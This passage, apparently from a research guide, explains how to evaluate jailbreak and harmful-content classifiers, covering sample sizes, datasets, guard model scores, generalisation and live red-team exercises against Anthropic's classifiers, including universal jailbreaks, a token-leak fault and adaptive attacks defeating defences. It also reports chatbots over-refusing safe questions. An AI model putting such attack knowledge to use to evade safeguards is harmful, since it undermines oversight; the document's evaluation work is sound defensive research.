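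The share of attacks in this example is low but plausible. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. Those figures are from 2022 and concern harmful content, so they are only a rough guide to how often people attempt jailbreaks today. Because harmful text is so rare in real traffic, developers build test sets with a much larger share of it. A random sample of a million messages would be expensive to label and might contain only 100 useful attacks.

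How much low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged messages. Blocking 10,000 harmless messages would annoy many users, and suspending their accounts would be worse. Sending the messages to a second, more accurate classifier takes only some computing time. It is therefore acceptable for Anthropic's probe to send a second classifier traffic that is probably almost all harmless.

### How many examples are enough

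A classifier that catches every attack in a test may still miss some attacks of the same kind. As with repeated attempts at a repaired jailbreak, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the true miss rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier misses none of 300 attacks, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the kind of attack in the sample.

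The same calculation applies to false alarms. To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the researcher needs about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarm among them. For the rate of 0.0095% in the example above, she would need nearly 32,000. Harmless text is easy to collect but tedious to check, and a few mislabelled attacks among 32,000 messages would make the measurement unreliable.

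If the classifier makes errors, its measured error rate has a margin of error. With 95% recall, the margin is about one percentage point either way for 2,000 independent attacks and about four for 100. Hu used roughly 200 examples per benchmark, half of them harmless, and calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test examples to see how much the result varies. The ranking of his models by F1 was already stable with about 100 examples per benchmark, but his models differed greatly. Sets that small would not reliably separate two classifiers whose recall differs by one percentage point.

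All these figures assume that each example supplies independent evidence, which many jailbreak collections do not. Somebody may write one template and insert 50 different requests, and a classifier that recognises the template will probably catch all 50. If n prompts come in groups of m, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

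For 1,000 prompts built from 20 templates, with 50 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template, the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. A perfect score would then put an upper bound of roughly 7% on the miss rate, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 prompts were independent.

The researcher won't know ρ in advance, but she can estimate it from her results, or bootstrap whole templates instead of single prompts, which doesn't require knowing ρ. Adding templates helps more than adding requests to existing ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 templates can never give more information than 40 independent prompts, however many requests each template contains.

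### Public datasets

Researchers usually download a labelled set of examples, if one is available, rather than label thousands themselves. Markov and colleagues released one with their paper. Its texts come from language models and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its labels follow OpenAI's 2022 policy. OpenAI left out its customers' messages for privacy reasons. The set can be used to test whether a classifier recognises harmful content, but it is of little use for testing jailbreak detection, which the policy was not written to cover.

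A labelled test set favours classifiers that share its labelling policy. On OpenAI's test data for hateful content, OpenAI's classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.80, against 0.69 for Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for abuse. On comments labelled by Jigsaw, the group that runs Perspective, Perspective did better, scoring 0.98 for toxic comments against 0.93 for OpenAI's classifier. Markov and colleagues could match some categories only approximately, but the pattern is what one would expect if each developer had trained its classifier on its own definitions.

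WildGuardMix is closer to what a jailbreak researcher needs. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) built it at the Allen Institute for AI to train and test a guard of the same name. It has about 92,000 labelled examples, of which 86,759 are for training. The test portion started from 1,725 pairs of a prompt and an answer. Three people labelled each pair, marking whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The set includes plain requests and requests disguised with tactics from real conversations. Some of the disguised requests are harmless, so a guard cannot score well by treating every disguised prompt as harmful.

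The annotators agreed only moderately about harm. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for answers, compared with 0.72 for refusals. Rao and colleagues dropped examples without a majority label, then used GPT-4 to find labels to recheck. This probably removed many mistakes, but not real disagreement about where harm begins. A difference of a point or two between guards on this set may therefore reflect which annotators' judgements their labels match.

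An offline test on WildGuardMix also depends on queries that other people made to live models. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write many of the prompts and to label the training answers, and the hosted model GPT-3.5 wrote some of the answers. When people checked 500 of GPT-4's labels, the labels matched the human majority for 92% of prompts, 82% of answers and 95% of refusals.

Researchers often use *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) to test for false alarms. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, with 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Others involve figures of speech, video games, historical events or fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by small edits, to catch any model that accepts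 everything.

Röttger and colleagues designed the set for chatbots. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.89 and 0.97, but they were judging whether a chatbot's reply was a refusal, which is easier to judge than harm. There is no agreement figure for the prompts themselves, because Röttger and colleagues wrote each one to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

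XSTest is good for finding guards that react to alarming words, but not for estimating false alarms in ordinary use. Its questions are deliberately difficult, so most guards will flag them more often than everyday messages. It is also small. Even a perfect result on its 250 safe questions would only bound the false positive rate on such questions at about 1.2%, which is too high for the service with a million messages.

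### Guard models and their scores

A guard model is a language model trained to act as a safety classifier. Meta released Llama Guard as an open model in 2023, and later papers have used its successive versions as a baseline. In 2024, Rao and colleagues found that the first two versions performed much better on plain requests than on disguised ones. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 85.6% on the plain prompts in their test set and 46.1% on the disguised prompts, where their own guard model, WildGuard, scored 85.5%. WildGuard had an advantage because its training data was built in the same way as the test set, but this does not explain the drop in Llama Guard's score.

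*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 open guards, including all four generations of Llama Guard. Its benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and 5,000 exchanges in which open-weight models respond to them. It also covers reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their final answer. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for some of the guards. The last row estimates, from the share of unsafe texts in the benchmark, what a program would score if it flagged everything.

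| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| NemotronGuard | 8 billion | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| GPTSafeGuard | 20 billion | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
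| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Flag everything | none | about 73 | about 63 | about 62 |

Newer guards clearly do better than the Llama Guard line on this benchmark. But F1 can be misleading, as the last row shows: a useless program would score higher than Llama Guard 4 on prompts. Llama Guard 4 is still useful, but it flags sparingly, and F1 doesn't count the harmless texts it correctly leaves alone. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip that also presents guard models, found that Llama Guard 4 had the lowest false alarm rate of the guards it compared, at 6.8%. It also found that Llama Guard 4 trailed the paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard by 13 to 15 F1 points in English.

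Llama Guard 4 also did no better than Llama Guard 3 on text in other comparisons. *RealGuard* (2026) reports weighted F1 scores of 68.8% for version 3 and 65.5% for version 4 on requests, and 65.1% and 64.4% on answers. Both versions caught only a little over half of the harmful answers. In *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), they scored 61.9% and 60.0% on answers, while a version of Nvidia's Nemotron guard scored 72.9%. These scores cover only text, although Llama Guard 4 can also classify images.

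The labels in *TRACE* warrant some caution. Three language models voted on each text, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could support its verdict with an exact quotation. One of the three was a Qwen model, from the same family as Qwen3Guard, so the two could make some of the same mistakes. The 5,000 exchanges are also not fully independent, because up to four models answered each prompt.

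Harmful answers are harder to recognise than harmful prompts. Fourteen of the 18 guards in *TRACE* did best on prompts, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports the same pattern on three older benchmarks that label both. A guard's average score on prompts therefore probably overstates how well it will classify answers.

Many of the best published scores for guards come from their own developers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores on prompts of 90.9% and 92.1% for its two guards across seven benchmarks, ahead of a PolyGuard model at 87.0%. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a PolyGuard model averages 89.4% and the paper's own guard averages 87.7%. PolyGuard's two averages differ by 2.4 points, probably because the papers chose different benchmarks. This difference is larger than the 1.7-point gap between the two guards in *GLiGuard*, so readers cannot combine the two papers' scores into one ranking.

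Small leads within a single paper also mean little. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an overall F1 score of 84.91% for its own LLaDA-Guard, 84.83% for WildGuard, 83.23% for NemoGuard and 82.75% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard is far too small to matter. The difference was larger on harmless prompts that look harmful, where LLaDA-Guard made fewer mistakes than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. WildGuard, a 2024 model, scores higher than Qwen3Guard here but well below it on the answers in *TRACE*, which suggests that the ranking can depend on the benchmark.

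*Exstill* is more persuasive on this point because its own guard did not come first. It tested every guard on the same held-out examples, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first, by at most one point. Qwen3Guard also beat a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI safeguard model. Size is a poor guide to quality in other comparisons too. In *GLiGuard*, the largest model, ShieldGemma-27B, did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

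A general-purpose model can also serve as a classifier, and two of the top three systems in *Omni-UBench* were general-purpose. Hu compared such models with four dedicated guards on the same examples. The guards raised fewer false alarms and had more reliable confidence scores, but several missed more of the harmful content in categories their documentation did not cover. A researcher should therefore compare a guard's stated categories with her own policy before treating a miss as a failure of the guard.

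The published evidence is good enough to draw up a shortlist, and PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are sensible candidates for 2026. She can run versions of all three on her own machine. She would then set each guard's threshold to give the same false positive rate on her development examples and compare recall on her test examples. A guard that leads on public benchmarks may not have the best recall on her examples, and scores can drop on new text, as they have on ToxicChat, a set drawn from real conversations.

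### Hosted moderation services

A researcher's program sends text to a hosted classifier through an address called an endpoint, which returns a verdict. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes an endpoint that classifies text or images without generating a reply. The endpoint returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts.

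She should call the standalone moderation endpoint, because OpenAI also lets developers request moderation scores as part of an ordinary query to a chatbot model, and in that case the model still generates an answer. A one-line difference in her script could send 2,000 jailbreak prompts to a live model instead of only classifying them.

The categories may also fit her prompts badly. None covers jailbreaks themselves, so the service would probably not flag a disguised request for a cake recipe. In 2024, Rao and colleagues used an earlier version's toxicity labels to detect harmful prompts in their test set and measured an F1 score of only 12%. OpenAI has since replaced the underlying model, and its current list of categories includes illegal advice, so the score is better evidence of the effect of a mismatched policy than of the service's current quality.

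OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating, so she should save the raw scores and record the date and model name. OpenAI has identified one version by date, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, in a developer document. The service is free within rate limits, which may slow down a test with tens of thousands of harmless messages.

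OpenAI's guide does not state whether flagged submissions count against the account that sends them. It suggests that developers use the results to intervene "with accounts that submit flagged content", but this refers to users of the developer's own application. OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* says that calls do not count towards monthly usage limits, but this concerns quotas, not enforcement. The service is built for harmful text, but that is not a promise that nobody will review the account. OpenAI's storage rules vary by endpoint, and approved organisations can get stricter controls on data retention, but reduced storage would not guarantee immunity from enforcement.

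OpenAI explicitly tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material and not to send suspected material to this model. For the rest of her set, the researcher can ask OpenAI in writing whether a batch of labelled attacks is acceptable and whether it could affect her account. If the company does not reply, she can leave the hosted service out of her comparison and run an open guard model on her own machine.

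## How far scores on labelled data carry over to new attacks and real traffic

A classifier that catches 95% of the attacks in a labelled set may catch a much smaller share of new attacks or of those in real chatbot traffic. Researchers check this by testing classifiers on data from sources not used in training, or on real messages sent to a deployed system. Both kinds of study have found large drops in performance, although some published figures exaggerate them.

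### Tests on unseen sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts included office emails and ordinary instructions. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four open-weight models and tested them in two ways.

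Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the classifier has already trained on data from every source in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one.

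| Model | Every source seen in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe ranked 0.4% of such pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Part of this increase may come from differences in score scale, because the held-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two of the datasets) and the best threshold varied widely between them. A researcher could probably recover some of the loss by choosing a new threshold on a small labelled sample from the new source.

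Accuracy on single datasets fell by 1 to 25 points, and how far it fell was hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the office emails.

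In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten already trained, downloadable guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones, many of which presented a harmful request as research or business. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. The paper gives separate results for nine of the guards. The recall columns are estimates calculated from Young's totals.

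| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Fall in points | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
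| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

The falls in accuracy are misleading for some guards, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that seldom flags anything does well on harmless prompts and loses accuracy when they become scarce, even if it catches attacks as well as before. The recall estimates remove most of this effect by assuming that each guard treated the ten harmless new prompts as it treated harmless prompts in general. LlamaGuard-3-8B then loses about 3 points instead of 26: it was poor on both sets. Qwen3Guard still loses about 61. (Young's counts for the individual sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total, so the estimates are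 approximate.)

The three guards with the best public scores therefore lost about half their recall or more. It is uncertain how far this would hold for other new attacks. Young's team wrote all 145 prompts, in styles they expected to work, and some of the labels are debatable. One example in the paper is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Many policies would permit that question, so a guard that lets it through may not have made a mistake. The annotators agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89), but the guards' developers might have labelled some prompts differently.

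Young also found that testing a guard offline can create new harmful text. Some guards are language models that write out their verdicts, and two of them sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of Nemotron's responses and 11.1% of the smaller Granite guard's. Researchers can limit this by capping the guard's output at the few tokens a verdict needs.

### Causes that a researcher can check offline

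Test items may have been in the classifier's training data, which is called contamination. Known jailbreaks are especially prone to it, since anyone building a classifier could have downloaded the same 2,000 prompts as the researcher. Young suspected contamination but could not prove it, because new prompts also differ from old ones in style and difficulty.

If the training data is public, the researcher can search it for exact and near copies of her test items. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the 18 datasets had an exact copy in another dataset, but all of these were harmless, so copied attacks do not explain the drop on held-out sources. If a guard's developer has not released its training data, the researcher can compare the guard's recall on attacks published before and after its release, matched for subject and technique. A large difference would suggest, but not prove, that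 the guard was trained on some of the older attacks.

A classifier may also learn the style of a dataset instead of learning to recognise harm. Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could label prompts from those datasets correctly just by recognising their source. Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from, using Llama's activations, and it was right 89% of the time. Anyone can run this check on a labelled set before testing a guard on it.

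Fomin then looked for individual features that depended on one dataset. A tool called a sparse autoencoder converts activations into a long list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, and the probe gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset *i* in turn and calculated

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ),

where *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset *i*. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, *r* is 0.03 and the feature was useful mainly for that dataset. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features had an *r* below 0.5. Yet removing all 14 hardly changed the results, because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

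The researcher can make this shortcut less useful by taking harmless and harmful examples from the same sources, but she should still test on sources left entirely out of training.

Differences in prompt length matter a great deal in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a long harmless passage can hide a short harmful one. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is about −0.9, and the probe misses the same 50 harmful tokens. Google's researchers got better results on long prompts with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. They could measure the improvement offline because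 they had left long prompts out of the training data and included them in the test data.

A guard can also score lower because its policy differs from the one used to label the data, as with OpenAI's classifier and Jigsaw's labels. Fomin ran ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector on the same collection. It caught every attempt to extract a password and 74% of the jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests. Those requests contain no injection, so by the detector's definition it was probably right to let them through. Llama Guard caught 97% of the harmful requests and 15% of the attempts to extract a password. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes the same problem for companies that deploy a ready-made guard, whose policy was fixed during training and may differ from their own.

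Reporting recall by category usually exposes such a mismatch. The researcher can also have people relabel a sample of the prompts where the guard's verdict differs from the label, using her written policy and without seeing the verdict or the original label.

Some labels are wrong under any policy. *AQuA* (2023) shows labelling errors in several widely used benchmarks, including one for hate speech, and *Protect* (2025) criticises many public safety datasets for noisy, keyword-based labels. Such labels are especially harmful because they reward a classifier for reacting to alarming words.

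*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) found that a simple method of finding errors beat more complicated ones. As in OpenAI's check of its own training data, a model scores examples it did not see in training, but Chong and colleagues sorted these by loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. People then check the examples with the highest loss first. Deleting these examples unread would make the test too easy, because it would also remove correctly labelled attacks that have a high loss because they are hard to recognise.

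### Scores on real messages

People write to chatbots differently from how they write on social media, where much of the older training data came from. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample of messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 messages in the dataset, about 7% are toxic and just under 2% are jailbreak attempts.

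At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective caught 2.7%. When the tools did flag a message, they were usually right, and lower thresholds would have caught more. But in a trial on 720 messages, Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic messages well from harmless ones.

ToxicChat also compares copies of the same small language model trained on different datasets. One trained on six older toxicity datasets caught 37% of the toxic messages and 5% of the jailbreaks. Another, trained on half of ToxicChat, caught 69% of the toxic messages and 84% of the jailbreaks in the other half. The comparison favours the second model, because both halves came from the same two weeks of the same demonstration, and Fomin's results suggest that this model would do worse on another chatbot's messages. The makers of the tools tested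 in ToxicChat have since updated them, so those results are historical, but the dataset is still useful for testing classifiers trained on other data.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's customers. They tested each on other customer messages. For hateful content, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.42 to 0.55 and 0.84. For self-harm, it rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and 0.62. Each step added more data as well as a different kind, but the customer messages helped far more than the slightly larger set of synthetic examples, at least for self-harm. Customer messages were usually much longer than the public examples and often contained worked examples for the model to copy.

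OpenAI masked personal details in messages, then selected some to label at random, some because the current classifier scored them as harmful, and some because the classifier was unsure about them. About 40% of the messages selected this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. This method is efficient for collecting training data but poor for estimating how much harm a classifier misses, because only the random part can include harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

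More recently, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier to detect concerning conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that providers can find it difficult to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from somebody who wants to build a bomb. They tested the classifier on synthetic prompts because the agency could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

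Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 would have been harmless. Zero false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3.7%.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A later stage, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic but gives no error rates for it, so readers cannot compare its performance there with its results on the synthetic test.

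Better synthetic prompts might have included conversations about the news, but nobody can anticipate every harmless subject. The difficulty of a question also affects how often harmless questions are flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark and 26% of those in a much harder one.

### Silent deployment

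A provider can test a new classifier on real messages before letting it block any. In silent deployment, which engineers usually call shadow deployment, the classifier scores live traffic while the existing system still makes the decisions. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), from a neighbouring field, describes this as the usual first step in deploying a new model. Cunningham and colleagues used it to measure how often their final system would flag production traffic.

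A silent run can quickly reveal mistakes that an offline test missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked an AI agent's work for signs of fabricated text. The monitor had passed a small offline test, with no false alarms on four harmless cases. On its first silent run, it raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that roughly ten sources shared, an error that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. That record is good evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

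Silent deployment has the same weakness with rare attacks. In the earlier example of a million messages, the classifier raises 10,094 flags, and 95 of them are real attacks. Reviewers can read all the flagged messages and calculate precision exactly, but to estimate recall they also need to estimate how many attacks are among the 989,906 messages it passed. If they read 3,000 of these at random and find no attack, the classifier may still have missed up to about 990, so its recall could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. They would have to read about 31,000 without finding an attack to show that recall was above half.

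Checking a classifier on real traffic requires strangers to read many private conversations. Masking names helps, but people may still recognise someone from the details of a story, and masking can remove context that a reviewer needs. A provider can publish the share of messages flagged without anyone reading them, which gives an upper limit on false alarms as a share of all traffic. Somebody has to check the flagged messages to find out how many flags were mistaken. Sharing messages with outside researchers is even harder, which is why OpenAI's public test set contains no real user messages.

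Normally only the provider can run a silent deployment, because nobody else has the traffic. Lin and colleagues came close by using conversations from Vicuna's website, with the Vicuna team's consent. The site told users that it might redistribute their conversations. Lin and colleagues labelled the messages themselves instead of hiring online workers, and removed the personal details they found. They also sent messages to OpenAI's and Perspective's hosted classifiers, but considered this benign. Another research group could do the same with its own chatbot, but its users would probably differ from those of a large commercial service.

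### When better data is enough

If the researcher's classifier does badly on a held-out source, she can investigate without querying a live model. She can test it on new prompts to find out whether contamination inflated her earlier result, and relabel the examples to find out whether she and the classifier's developer disagree about policy. She can also add long prompts, current events and difficult scientific questions to the test set as she finds that they cause errors. Conversations that users have agreed to share are even better for testing, though they go out of date.

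An outsider cannot measure a classifier's false alarms on a commercial product's everyday traffic by sending the product attacks or harmless prompts, because neither shows what other users write. The outsider needs the provider to publish results from silent deployment, preferably with enough detail about the sampling and review for others to judge them.

Fresh data also cannot show what happens when attackers adapt to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but their evaluations typically used fixed attack sets or weak automated attacks. Silent deployment cannot show the effect of adaptation either, because a classifier that blocks nothing gives attackers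 no reason to change their approach.

To measure how well a system resists adaptive attackers, a researcher needs a working system for them to attack. She can run it on her own machine unless her claim is about a closed commercial product. Sending her 2,000 old jailbreaks to either system would show only whether those prompts still work, because a fixed set doesn't adapt to the system's defences.

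## What tests on live models add, and what can stand in for them

A jailbreak leads to harm only if the prompt gets past every layer of a product and the answer is of some use to the person who asked. Scoring an input classifier on stored prompts tests only the first layer. The remaining risk depends on the other layers, which may behave differently on the prompts that the first one misses.

### The chance of harm per attempt

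An attempt succeeds if the input classifier misses the prompt (I), the model complies (C), the output classifier misses the answer (O) and the answer is useful (U). The chance of all four is

P(harm) = P(I) × P(C | I) × P(O | I, C) × P(U | I, C, O),

where the vertical bar means "given". P(C | I), for example, is the model's rate of compliance on the prompts that the input classifier missed, which may differ from its rate on all prompts.

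Suppose the researcher's input classifier misses 5% of her 2,000 prompts, the model complies with 20% of those, the output classifier misses 30% of the harmful answers, and half of the answers it misses would be useful. Then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015, so 0.15% of her prompts, or three, would produce a useful answer.

If she measured the 20% and the 30% on all 2,000 prompts, the calculation may be badly wrong, because the 100 prompts that got through the input classifier are not a random sample. Innocent wording that hides the harm from that classifier may also hide it from the model and the output classifier. If the model complies with 80% of those 100 prompts and the output classifier misses 60% of the answers, the result is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%. She would get 24 useful answers instead of three, although her offline score for the input classifier would be the same.

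A prompt distorted enough to confuse a classifier may also confuse the model and get a poor answer, which would reduce the risk. A tester can't tell from the input classifier's score alone which effect is stronger.

That score gives her an upper limit on the chance of harm, because harm cannot be more likely than a failure of the first layer. Here the limit is 5%, or 100 harmful answers. If her classifier missed only one attack in a thousand, that limit might be all she needed. It is much less helpful for new attacks, because several of the guards that Young tested missed more than half of them.

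A provider can measure the later factors by adding layers one at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports such a test, on a random tenth of the prompts that human attackers wrote for an earlier exercise. About 14% succeeded against a model with only safety training, 2% after Anthropic added an input classifier, and 0.5% after it added an output classifier too. So the input classifier let through roughly one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the output classifier missed about a quarter of those. An outsider who attacked the finished product would learn only the 0.5% figure.

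Cunningham and colleagues examined the dependence between classifiers more directly by comparing how they ranked the same stored jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers built from separate language models agreed with each other more than one of them did with a probe. Pairing that classifier with the probe also blocked more attacks than pairing the two language models. A second layer that makes the same mistakes as the first therefore blocks fewer additional attacks than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

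### Authorised tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from live tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these classifiers on examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Testers mostly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject.

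For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated over two months. They were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. When Anthropic required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report met the standard on more than five questions.

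The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses that much will stop many attacks even if it is poor at telling them from harmless requests, so this test was weak evidence about any product people would want to use.

The live test revealed a fault that no labelled dataset could have exposed. After the output classifier correctly flagged an answer, the software around it kept sending text, so participants received up to 128 more tokens. Anthropic found this fault behind a report that had looked like a universal jailbreak.

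Anthropic then built a more practical version and ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against it, the test in which the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with ordinary users, refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Unguarded success was 86% on these prompts and only 14% on the human attackers' prompts, partly because Anthropic had kept a machine-generated prompt only if it worked on a model without safety training. The human attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, and even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of their prompts. The tests also defined success differently. One required half the detail of an unguarded answer, and the other required a quarter of its topics. A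 success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the prompts were chosen and what counted as success.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

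The conditions favoured the attackers. An automated grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, people in the demonstration took less than a week to find a single method that got answers to every question, which no method had done in the automated test of the improved classifiers. A fixed set of prompts, even a large and varied one, was a poor guide to what motivated people would achieve.

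Cunningham and colleagues repeated the paid exercise on four later systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and called the attack universal if it worked on all eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
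| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

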